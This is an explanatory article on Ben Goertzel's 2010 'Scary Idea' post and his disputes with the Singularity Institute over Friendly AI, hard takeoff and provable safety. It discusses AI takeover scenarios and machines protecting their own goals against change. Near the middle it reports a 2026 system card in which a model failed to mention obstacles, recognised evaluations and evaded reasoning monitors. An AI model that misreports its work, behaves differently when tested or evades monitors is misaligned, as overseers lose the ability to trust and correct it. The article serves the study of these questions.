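# Ben Goertzel's "Scary Idea" post and related disputes with the Singularity Institute, 2010–2013

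## The Singularity Institute, the AGI researchers and how the dispute began

The "Scary Idea" is Ben Goertzel's name for a claim he kept hearing from people in and around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit. The claim was that building advanced machine intelligence without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel, who was trying to build such a machine himself, rejected the claim in a blog post on 29 October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The argument resumed in 2012, when the institute's director published dialogues with Goertzel and two other researchers, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard. A separate dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, over how fast a thinking machine could improve itself, began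 in 2008 and was still going in 2017.

Most of these people knew each other. Goertzel had until recently been the institute's Director of Research, at least in title, and he was still one of its advisers when he wrote the post.

### The institute

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of artificial intelligence. He came to worry that a machine far cleverer than people might do enormous harm, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. (It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013.) Tyler Emerson led it until early 2009. His successor, Michael Vassar, had a biochemistry degree, an MBA and a job at an online music-licensing firm, and had helped the institute informally since its founding. In *Introducing Myself* (2009), Vassar asked donors and aspiring researchers to write to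 him from then on, and promised more published research.

The institute was small. Holden Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others there and reported a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and Vassar $60,000. Visiting fellows lived in the institute's accommodation and thought about decision theory, among other things. The investor Peter Thiel had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute received over the previous year.

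One of the main theoretical questions was how to build a program that can repeatedly rewrite its own code while keeping the same overall goal. The staff hoped the answers would one day let them assemble a team to build a safe machine, a project they thought might cost several million dollars a year. Meanwhile, they tried to publish papers in academic venues and interest more people in the problem.

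The public knew the institute mainly through its conference and its website. It started the Singularity Summit, a yearly meeting on the future of AI, in 2006 and ran it until Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the event. Goertzel enjoyed the Summits and praised the institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. The website, Less Wrong, was a community blog about clear thinking, built around the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that everything he knew about the subject came from Less Wrong, Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar. He thought the risks from AI deserved serious discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

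The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they published little technical work because their mission was to see safe AGI built before unsafe AGI, and publishing anything generally useful for building AGI could work against that. He answered that people with rare insights should be able to prove themselves by turning some of those insights into harmless products, such as translation software. The staff disagreed. Their caution is consistent with their beliefs, but it weakened their position in the dispute with Goertzel, who could judge their progress only by what they had made public.

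### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across most of the tasks people can do. Researchers contrast it with "narrow AI", programs that do one kind of job, such as playing chess. Nobody had built an AGI by 2010, so neither side in the dispute could examine one.

Friendly AI, with a capital F, is the institute's term for an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it grows more capable. The term does not imply a pleasant manner or weakness. In 2008, Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that comes to dominate all the others, and Yudkowsky objected. He replied that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly, provided that it did not go around killing people or ordering them about (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). He judged Friendliness by what the machine ultimately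 valued and how it finally behaved.

A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a very fast rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, driven by the AI improving itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, so the process might outrun any human attempt to intervene. The speed matters because people can watch a flawed AGI misbehave and correct it if the rise is slow, but may be unable to recover from their first serious mistake if it is fast enough.

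Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about which goal to give the machine. Yudkowsky (2004) presented it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to the part of his theory that describes what Friendliness is. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished to be. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses an example to show why following a literal request is not enough. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is would work out that a better-informed Fred would choose box B.

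The institute therefore still had to state a good goal precisely and find a way to keep a self-modifying machine pursuing it. Yudkowsky treated the 2004 paper as provisional. He joked in its introduction that it would not go badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

### The AGI researchers, and Goertzel in both camps

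Few AI researchers in 2010 were trying to build an AGI. Goertzel complained that a wealthy person who asked the AI expert at a local university about it would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries off. Those who did want to build one had only recently begun meeting regularly. Goertzel helped organise a small workshop in Bethesda, near Washington, in May 2006, and he and Pei Wang edited the resulting volume. A larger conference, AGI-08, followed at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The AI researcher Stan Franklin chaired it, and Goertzel and Wang were among the co-chairs. In his *Announcement* of the conference, Goertzel hoped for "an historic occasion" that would help turn AGI into a coherent field. The organisers accepted 49 papers and added a workshop on the social and ethical implications of the work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists further conferences in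 Arlington, Lugano and Mountain View over the next three years.

The two groups overlapped. Yudkowsky and Goertzel had already argued about such questions on email lists when they both sat on a panel about the ethics of AGI at the 2006 workshop. In early 2011 the institute's staff were preparing papers and demonstrations for that year's AGI conference. Yudkowsky hoped to make connections there that would help him recruit a Friendly AI team, because the conference was where people who could build these machines met.

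Goertzel belonged to both groups. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile on a university research group's website, lists him as head of the AI company Novamente, Director of Research of the Singularity Institute, and an organiser of the first two AGI conferences. OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, linked these roles. It combined several AI methods in one system, which he meant to teach somewhat like a child. The institute and Novamente provided its seed funding in 2008, and the institute's share paid for a couple of programmers to extract code from Novamente's proprietary software and turn it into the first version of OpenCog.

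Goertzel received the title along with the money. He writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he never directed any research at the institute apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way led to no change. He had much less to do with the institute once Vassar took over from Emerson. After the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, he eventually gave up the title because he was no longer directing anything there. He stayed on as an adviser and wrote without rancour that the institute had been "quite good to me, overall".

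Someone at the institute later gave a less friendly account. This person wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that the connection went no further than Emerson once thinking it a good idea to fund one of his projects. Critics had complained that the institute wrote no code and had nobody with academic credentials, and OpenCog and a Director of Research with a professor's title were meant to answer those complaints. The two accounts differ more in tone than in fact. Neither supports the idea that Goertzel was a research director who came to doubt his own programme, because he had never run the Friendly AI work or shared the view behind it.

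### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson, another outsider, had argued with the institute at length before Goertzel did. On 12 November 2008 he opened a debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias that ran through late 2008. It filled more than fifty posts, including a few by two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, and in particular whether there could be a local takeoff, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this a serious prospect, while Hanson expected any speed-up to be shared much more widely across the economy. Neither persuaded the other, and by the end they were writing posts about why they disagreed, with titles such as "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement". They debated in person in June 2011, and LessWrong Wiki's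 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a further post by Hanson in 2014, "I Still Don't Get Foom", and another exchange in 2017.

### The comments on Goertzel's blog

On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published an appeal for funding. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on their design, and he estimated that about 40% of the design was already implemented in software. He wanted to build an "AGI toddler", a machine with roughly the general intelligence of a small child. He estimated that this would take 33 people and, if the work was done in the United States, about $5 million a year for five years.

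Many of the readers who replied wrote about the end of the world. One anonymous commenter was glad that the money was lacking, since nobody had solved the Friendly AI problem. The commenter wrote that people had to get AGI exactly right the first time, "otherwise the future is lost", arguing that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with most but not all of them might produce a worthless future, and that a hard takeoff might leave no time to correct it. Even in a slower takeoff, the machine could behave well until it was strong enough to wipe people out. The commenter accepted that people might learn something from trying to build such systems, provided nobody ran them until the theory of Friendly AI was complete. The commenter also apologised for hoping that Goertzel would fail in his life's work.

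Goertzel asked for a link to a rigorous argument. The commenter sent him to Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value, which Goertzel read as a point about minds picked at random from all possible minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to pick one at random, and that he and his colleagues meant to build theirs deliberately, using human knowledge and aiming to benefit humans. This was a fair reply to the random-mind argument, but it did not address the worry about takeoff. His only answer to that was that he judged it fantastically unlikely that a toddler-level machine would become superhuman before anyone noticed.

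Another commenter tried arithmetic. Suppose that Goertzel is 99.9% sure that his machine is safe. The remaining 0.1% chance of killing six billion people comes to

0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000 expected deaths,

and so, the commenter concluded, going ahead was morally equivalent to committing the Holocaust. Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, answered in the same currency: about 50 million people die every year, and an AI that prevented half of those deaths would more than cover the expected loss. Both sums are correct and neither settles much, since the 0.1% was only an illustration and Pitt's half was a guess. The commenter had also set aside the special badness of losing humanity altogether, which for many people who worry about extinction is most of the harm.

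A later comment left out the probabilities and described anyone who went ahead while less than "100% sure that it's safe" as "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel objected that this turned a small chance into a certainty. The commenter compared AGI to a bridge, which engineers design for the worst load it might carry. Goertzel replied that bridge-builders have a theory of materials, which came from many people building things as well as from thinking about them, and that no comparable theory of Friendly AI existed.

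More people sent Goertzel similar private messages, and others asked him to explain clearly what he thought of the institute's position. He did so in a post nineteen days after the funding appeal. He quoted the Holocaust remark and added that its writer was probably not directly affiliated with the institute. Anna Salamon, an institute researcher, had spoken that summer to an online class he taught with his father, and he found her version of the point less exaggerated and more reasonable than the anonymous commenter's. But he also recalled some people at the institute telling him that AGI had to be exactly right the first time. He summarized the Scary Idea in his own words, drawing on what he had heard and read from "various individuals associated with SIAI", and stressed that he was not quoting any particular thinker.

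## Goertzel's October 2010 post and the first replies

Goertzel worded the Scary Idea in several ways, some stronger than others, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In his first version, if he or anyone else trying to build advanced AGI succeeds, they will very probably end the human race against its will. A few paragraphs later, he limited the claim to AGI built without a "provably non-dangerous" design or something close to it, such as Friendly AI. Without such a design, in this version, progress toward AGI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". When he later asked whether such a design is possible, he wrote "almost sure" instead of "highly likely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 70% might accept the weaker phrase and reject the stronger one.

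Goertzel agreed with much of what the institute believed, including that AGI carries significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. He worried less about takeoffs than about people, who might use an early AGI for mass destruction or hurry to build a superhuman one that then did harm of its own accord. A Less Wrong reader asked whether that last worry was different from the Scary Idea. The two are very close, but Goertzel blamed haste and bad intentions, while according to the Scary Idea even careful, well-meaning builders would probably kill everyone unless they had a proof of safety.

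Goertzel also pointed out that Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all knew the institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Another reader asked for a reference for Bostrom's opinion. Bostrom later became one of Goertzel's main opponents. In *Superintelligence* (2015), Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's book of the same name. Bostrom argued in the book that advanced AI is potentially a major threat to human survival, which still falls short of "almost sure", and that governments should regulate its development heavily.

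### The reconstructed argument

Goertzel had not found a full written argument for the Scary Idea, a complaint he took up again with the institute in 2012, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very rarely be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so a machine with roughly human values is likely to turn quickly into one with little or no respect for them.
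3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. That was generous. Suppose that "fairly likely" means 60% and "highly likely" means 90%. The chance of a takeoff that ends badly is then

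0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54,

or roughly even odds. The claims about random minds and fragile values do not raise this figure, because they are reasons for expecting a takeoff to end badly. Anyone who wants to reach "almost sure" needs a nearly certain takeoff, or some other route to extinction.

Less Wrong readers debated the argument's premises at length under a link to *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Anyone could comment there, so the replies show how the institute's sympathisers defended the argument but are not the institute's official answers.

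### Random minds and the Rutgers exchange

Goertzel had already heard the argument about random minds from Anna Salamon, in her 2010 guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. He described the exchange to Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers had carefully based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she replied that a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being Friendly.

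Goertzel told Salamon, as he also wrote on his blog, that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give a machine goals that looked Friendly and an architecture roughly like a human mind's, but more rational in choosing actions. They would then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then fell back on arguing that some risk would remain and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel had never denied that risk. He said his arguments with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and two other advocates of the institute's views had gone much the same way.

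This is one side's memory, and Goertzel said he was paraphrasing. Salamon may have put her claim less strongly than he remembered.

Goertzel's answer shows that a random draw is a poor model of engineering. But people who talk about random minds usually want to show how small the target is. One Less Wrong commenter argued that it is so small that anything short of a proof leaves almost no chance of hitting it. Goertzel's builders would be aiming at the target, but how much that helps depends on how well they understand it.

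Another commenter, FrankAdamek, doubted that a caring upbringing would be enough. He wrote that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and that a tiger may still bite off its keeper's arm after years of affection. Goertzel had partly anticipated this objection by asking for a roughly human architecture. But he also wanted the machine to pursue its goals more rationally than people do, and he had no evidence yet of how such a machine would turn out if raised with care.

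Goertzel found the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible". His one reservation was that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, and so a reluctance to crush other minds, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. (He and Muehlhauser returned in 2012 to whether intelligence limits the goals a mind can have.) Some readers suggested that a machine would have a practical reason to spare people, because it would gain by cooperating with them. One invoked comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner, because nobody can do everything at once. Vladimir Nesov replied that the principle compares trading with a partner to ignoring them, whereas a powerful machine might also be able to turn the partner into something more productive with little effort. A machine would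 not necessarily do this, but the possibility means that gains from trade cannot guarantee people's safety.

### Fragile values

Goertzel doubted that human value is particularly fragile. He thought it was fairly robust, arguing that it had changed through history, already took many forms, and would probably keep changing alongside AGI.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* makes a different claim from the one Goertzel rejected. Yudkowsky was quite happy with change. If things go well, he wrote, the future will contain beings and pleasures that people today could not understand. His claim was that human value has several parts and that the loss of just one of them could make the whole future worthless. He imagined a mind with nearly everything people value except their dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value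 the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky was not sure that this last one is possible.)

The changes Goertzel had in mind are different. When people revised their morals, they judged the new ones by other things they cared about, and they still got bored and wanted real friends. Yudkowsky argued that improvement requires a standard of what is better, and that only human brains contain the standard people would want. The values of a machine without that standard may also change, but there is no reason to expect them to improve. So the fact that values change over time does not answer the essay. The variety Goertzel pointed to supports him a little more, since very different cultures have produced lives worth living.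 But those cultures all consisted of people, who differ far less from one another than from the minds Yudkowsky imagined.

Yudkowsky said that the essay's conclusion rested on about three-quarters of what he had written on Overcoming Bias, but he did not restate that argument. His examples are also limited to minds that control the entire future. They show how much harm an omission could do in that case, but not how often builders would make one or how often one machine would gain so much control.

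One Less Wrong commenter thought that Goertzel had misdescribed the premise. The main problem, this reader wrote, is that roughly human values are hard to put into a machine in the first place, not that they might drift afterward. Most AGI programmers, in this reader's view, underestimate how complex those values are and settle for makeshift solutions. Goertzel himself supplied some of the evidence for this later in the post, when he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said that people grasp it largely without being able to put it into words. Another commenter defended him by comparing human ethics to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that a very simple formula generates. A few simple principles might lie behind the apparent mess of ethics too, but nobody in the discussion produced any that a programmer could have used.

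### Takeoff from an unproven design

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but had no confidence in anyone's estimate of the odds, including his own. He did not expect a hard takeoff before a machine had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He gave a blunter reason in a comment quoted on Less Wrong, saying that the first human-level AGIs would not be clever enough to redesign themselves into something vastly more intelligent. He said every actual AGI researcher he knew could see this.

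Goertzel's talk of "toddler-level" machines drew the sharpest replies. One reader protested that human toddlers turn themselves into capable adults using brains made of meat. Others corrected this analogy, pointing out that a child grows along a preset course and does not study its own brain and improve the design. But they thought the comparison with children had misled Goertzel too, because a machine's source code is much easier to read than a brain, and a program that matched a toddler in some respects might far exceed adults in others, perhaps including programming. This was a good reason not to judge the risk by a machine's overall mental age, but these readers knew no more than Goertzel about how quickly a machine with that mixture of abilities could improve itself.

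Goertzel had no strong opinion about where a takeoff would lead if it began with an apparently friendly but unproven machine. He suspected that the answer depended on many features of the machine, which people would identify by experimenting with early AGIs. A Less Wrong commenter compared such a machine to untested software, arguing that programmers are bad at predicting what a complex program will do outside the cases they have tried, so a self-improving AGI would probably have bugs in the part meant to stop it from killing everyone. Someone asked whether the machine could repair its own bugs, and was told that it could repair some but would not want to repair a bug in its goals.

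That last point is strong, because a machine judges proposed changes by the goals it already has. The comparison with ordinary software is weaker, because most bugs make a program useless, whereas this danger requires a machine that works very well in every respect except its goals. Another reader disputed the assumption that a machine that fails to serve human values exactly would wipe people out. This reader saw "a lot of wiggle room" between the two and thought the human race might well survive without a godlike machine made in its own image.

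### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel doubted that a mathematical proof of safety was possible, even if the Scary Idea were true. A proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and he wondered whether most scientists or the institute itself would decide which assumptions were reasonable. He also argued that because a computer is a physical object, the next revision of physics might make a proof about it irrelevant. He added that a proof could not rule out aliens waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat everyone.

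Yudkowsky had claimed much less than this. Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a post from that March, quotes him as saying that the proof would cover only what happens inside the processor, not whether the outcome in the physical universe is good. It might show, for example, that the AI will try to achieve a given goal in light of its beliefs, and will still do so after each time it rewrites itself. Goertzel had therefore published the answer to his own point about physics seven months before he made it. But a machine could satisfy such a proof and still do terrible harm if its beliefs were false or its makers had given it the wrong goal.

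Goertzel's other two doubts applied even to the narrower proof. One was about how to specify the goal. Even if somebody proved that machines of a certain design always pursue a given goal, they would still have to define "safety" or "Friendliness" with mathematical precision to use the proof, and Goertzel did not think anyone knew how. He expected a machine to learn human values best by living among people, which makes guarantees difficult. He dismissed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal, as good science fiction, and admitted that his own alternative came with no guarantee either.

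Goertzel also strongly suspected that any mind with great general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power must be partly unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work, but offered no proof. The institute's supporters could have replied that a machine's goals may be reliable even if its actions are unpredictable. A chess program, for example, can find moves its programmers did not foresee while still playing to win. It was an open question whether this held for a machine that can rewrite its own goal system, and Goertzel had tried to answer it with a design of his own.

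### GOLEM

Goertzel's answer was GOLEM, a design for an AGI that would keep its original goals while improving itself. He had described it in *Chinese Parent Theorem* before naming it. A friend from China had told him that a self-modifying machine needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals, and Goertzel realised that his design already had such a parent.

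The parent is a component called the Goal Evaluator. It stands outside the rest of the system and scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. A Predictor estimates how likely a given program is to bring about each of those futures, and a Tester checks candidate Predictors by asking how well they would have forecast the machine's own past. A Searcher looks for better programs. Finally, a fixed Metaprogram chooses the program that will actually run the machine. For each candidate program P, it works out

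expected goal achievement = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W),

where the sum runs over the possible futures W, Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate and G(W) is the parent's score. The Metaprogram picks the candidate with the highest total. It chooses new Searchers and Predictors too, so the machine can become far more intelligent while the parent, the Tester and the Metaprogram stay as they are.

Goertzel then made preserving this arrangement part of the goal. A program that planned to dismantle it would score low and lose to one that did not. He conjectured that one could prove the machine would keep its structure as long as the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He had got partway through a proof the day before, then put it aside for more practical work.

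The design leaves most of the difficulty with the parent. If the parent is another machine of the same kind, it needs a parent too, and Goertzel joked about a Chinese grandparent. The chain has to end in a person or a piece of fixed code. He thought the really hard problem was to update the goal as the world changed while keeping the goal's spirit, and GOLEM does not solve that.

GOLEM also needed far too much computation to be practical. In March Goertzel had been fairly relaxed about this, since a builder could start from OpenCog and use ordinary shortcuts to search for programs. But he told a commenter that it was unclear how much one would have to assume to prove anything interesting about a system that used shortcuts. By October he was calling the design "horribly computationally inefficient". He used GOLEM both to show how impractical provable safety was and to claim that it came closer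 to provable safety than anything the institute had made public. His argument about impracticality is the more convincing. His claim about the institute may have been true, but the institute had published very little, and he was comparing its work with a theorem he had not proved.

### Build first, then decide

Goertzel proposed learning about the ethics of AGI by experiment. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study the systems' behavior and cognition, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because the risks looked too great, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and restrain dangerous technologies.

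Goertzel thought that holding back AGI development had victims too, since many people die every day of diseases that advanced AGI could help cure. He suggested replying to people who accused him of preparing a Holocaust that they were killing his grandma.

Anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will object that an early system might take off while researchers are still studying it. On Less Wrong this became an argument about testing. Several programmers were appalled by the idea of finishing a complex program without running it. Their opponents answered that the parts can be tested safely, but running the whole program might start the takeoff, so the proof has to come first. As a compromise, one reader suggested building AGIs with IQs of perhaps 180 to 220, preventing them from redesigning themselves, and having them work out a Friendly design with a proof that people could check. Others asked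 how anyone would hold a machine at that level or stop it from altering itself through a security hole.

Goertzel's reply that early machines would not be clever enough to take off may well be right about toddler-level machines, but it gets weaker as machines improve. His programme depends on better machines, because researchers can learn only so much about a superhuman mind from a robot butler's good behaviour. His last step is also in doubt, because he listed a pause among humanity's options but wrote near the end of the same post that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, the experiments could show that the next step was too dangerous and somebody would take it anyway. Several Less Wrong readers saw that this problem affects the institute's plan at least as much, because a team that waits for a proof may lose to one that does not.

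The leading AI companies now work much more as Goertzel proposed than as the institute did, building systems and studying them without first proving them safe. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces a document used to train the company's Claude models, which mostly explains in plain language why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This is closer to Goertzel's informal teaching than to an exact goal G, although Anthropic also wants the models to put human oversight first, because they may have picked up flawed values. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Goertzel had hoped for findings like these, which nobody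 could have made without building the systems. But OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Goertzel's programme depends on researchers being able to learn how a model will behave outside tests, and they learn less about this from a test if the model behaves better when it recognises one.

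## The institute's 2012 dialogues with Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard

Goertzel wrote his own four-premise argument for the Scary Idea in 2010 because nobody had shown him a finished one. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he promised to revise the post if a reader sent him a link to a clear argument, but warned that he had already at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

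Three days later, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, the Less Wrong user XiXiDu (2010) asked the institute for the missing document. XiXiDu wanted a paper that gave the probabilities behind the institute's priorities and the reasoning that produced them. It would compare AI with other threats to humanity, weigh the downsides of slowing research, and consider how dangerous a superhuman mind would be without advanced nanotechnology. It would also discuss the lack of any sign of alien machines, which astronomers might expect to see if civilisations often lost control of their AIs. One reader answered that there were no data, only order-of-magnitude guesses, and that publishing those would give hostile readers something to attack. XiXiDu replied that a formula would be enough, with variables that readers could fill in with their own guesses.

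Goertzel joined the discussion and predicted how such an exercise would end. He thought people knew so little about the premises that hardly anything would follow from them with confidence. A formal argument would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI. Some invented numbers show what he meant. Suppose that the chance of a hard takeoff, and the chance of a bad outcome if there is one, could each be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The chance of both then runs from

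0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

or from 1% to 81%. Even the top of that range falls short of "almost sure", and even the bottom is a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. But the result depends on the ranges, and anyone with good grounds for putting both figures above 95% would get more than 90%. Goertzel was really predicting that nobody would turn out to have such grounds.

By March 2012 a critic had examined the case premise by premise in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which calls it "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many separate claims must all be true for the conclusion to hold. But Muehlhauser believed that many different paths could lead to an intelligence explosion, and multiplying probabilities along a single path understates the danger if other paths lead to the same outcome.

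### Muehlhauser's concession

The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel began in January 2012 with the nature of rationality and reached the Scary Idea in March. Goertzel said that Michael Anissimov, a longtime institute staff member, had promised him a rigorous argument after the 2010 post and never delivered it. He would have been satisfied without mathematics, with something like the philosopher David Chalmers's careful paper on the Singularity. When he pressed people at the institute, they tended to send him to Less Wrong and say the argument was implicit there if he studied long enough.

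Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint and thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have written a paper like Chalmers's ten years earlier. He offered Goertzel "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he had just written with Anna Salamon. Goertzel agreed with most of it but found it beside the point. The paper claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which he thought almost obvious. People from the institute, however, kept telling him that his own work almost certainly *would* destroy humanity. He asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or call it a shared intuition and admit that no rigorous argument existed yet.

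Muehlhauser answered the same day, 11 March. He said that the Scary Idea was commonly held at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to write up arguments for whatever he ended up believing after trying to formalise them, which might be something weaker. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response". Muehlhauser had conceded that the argument was unwritten, but not that it rested on intuition alone. Still, after more than eleven years, the institute's director could not point an informed critic to such an argument for one of its most alarming beliefs.

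### Later attempts to write it down

Kaj Sotala, who was doing paid work for the institute, posted a draft within three weeks. In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Sotala (2012) called Goertzel's complaint valid and dropped the talk of random minds. He argued that even the carefully raised, roughly human-like machine Goertzel wanted to build would have "a very large chance" of being unFriendly.

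Sotala reasoned that people will eventually lose control of an AGI's behaviour, so its goals have to be right by then. Those goals are made of concepts, such as happiness or harm, that nobody can define fully. A machine that learns them from examples will probably learn something slightly different, because human behaviour fits many possible versions of a concept and the machine lacks the inborn biases that lead people to the same version. A powerful machine may then exploit the difference, and its makers cannot look inside it to check its concepts. He wrote that even a machine that had nearly everything right but understood "time" differently might end up destroying humanity.

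XiXiDu, playing the critic, asked why a superhuman mind told to make people happy would not work out what its makers had meant. Sotala replied that a machine does not treat its programming as an instruction from someone else. A hungry person who learns why evolution produced hunger does not stop being hungry. This is a good answer because understanding a designer's intention does not give anyone a reason to adopt it. The step about inborn biases is weaker, because Goertzel wanted a human-like architecture partly to supply such biases, and Sotala needed to show that a rough likeness would not be enough. Another reader complained that Sotala had numbered his paragraphs without defining an AGI. Sotala said he would return to the draft, but that the institute had so far preferred that he do other work.

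Muehlhauser had told Goertzel to expect a good treatment of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Goertzel later wrote that Yudkowsky had presented every idea in the book earlier and more thoroughly, though less formally. If so, much of the argument was already scattered through Yudkowsky's essays in 2010, as the institute's supporters had told Goertzel. But Bostrom did not claim near-certainty, so his book could not fully provide the argument Goertzel had asked for.

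Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares did claim something close to it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Goertzel replied on 1 October 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He wrote that its upshot was largely the same as that of his post fifteen years earlier: nobody can rule out that AGI will kill everyone, but it does not follow that it will. He also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out that the book's thesis covers only machines built with "anything remotely like current technologies". The Scary Idea made a similar exception for machines with a provably safe design.

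By then Goertzel feared the campaign against AGI more than he had in 2010. He thought it might drive development underground or hand control to a small elite. He was building a new system, Hyperon, along with networks meant to spread AGI among many owners. He had already called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept" in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, in May 2024. In 2026 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about the risk of extinction from AI. According to the transcript Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel gave his probability of doom as "π percent" because he thought nobody had a rational way to estimate it.

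Shapira then offered him an imaginary dial that would halve the time every AI project needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, since he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. He also told Shapira that the most dangerous period would be between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when national leaders might use early AGIs against one another. Turning the dial is therefore risky, because it would bring that period closer if someone else reached AGI first. He expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a significantly superhuman machine within six months to a year after that, which would leave little time for the patient study of early systems he had proposed in 2010.

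### Mickey Mouse and the orthogonality thesis

Sotala's argument assumes that a machine can be highly intelligent and still pursue a goal people would find absurd. Goertzel doubted this throughout his dialogue with Muehlhauser. He defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and admitted that by this definition the goal does not matter. A machine could be highly intelligent while trying to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But he felt this goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

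Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" meant here. The goal is stupid by human standards, but a machine with no other goal would be acting sensibly by pursuing it. He thought such a machine was unlikely ever to change its goal, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect their goals. The change would be a mistake by the machine's present goal, since it would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses.

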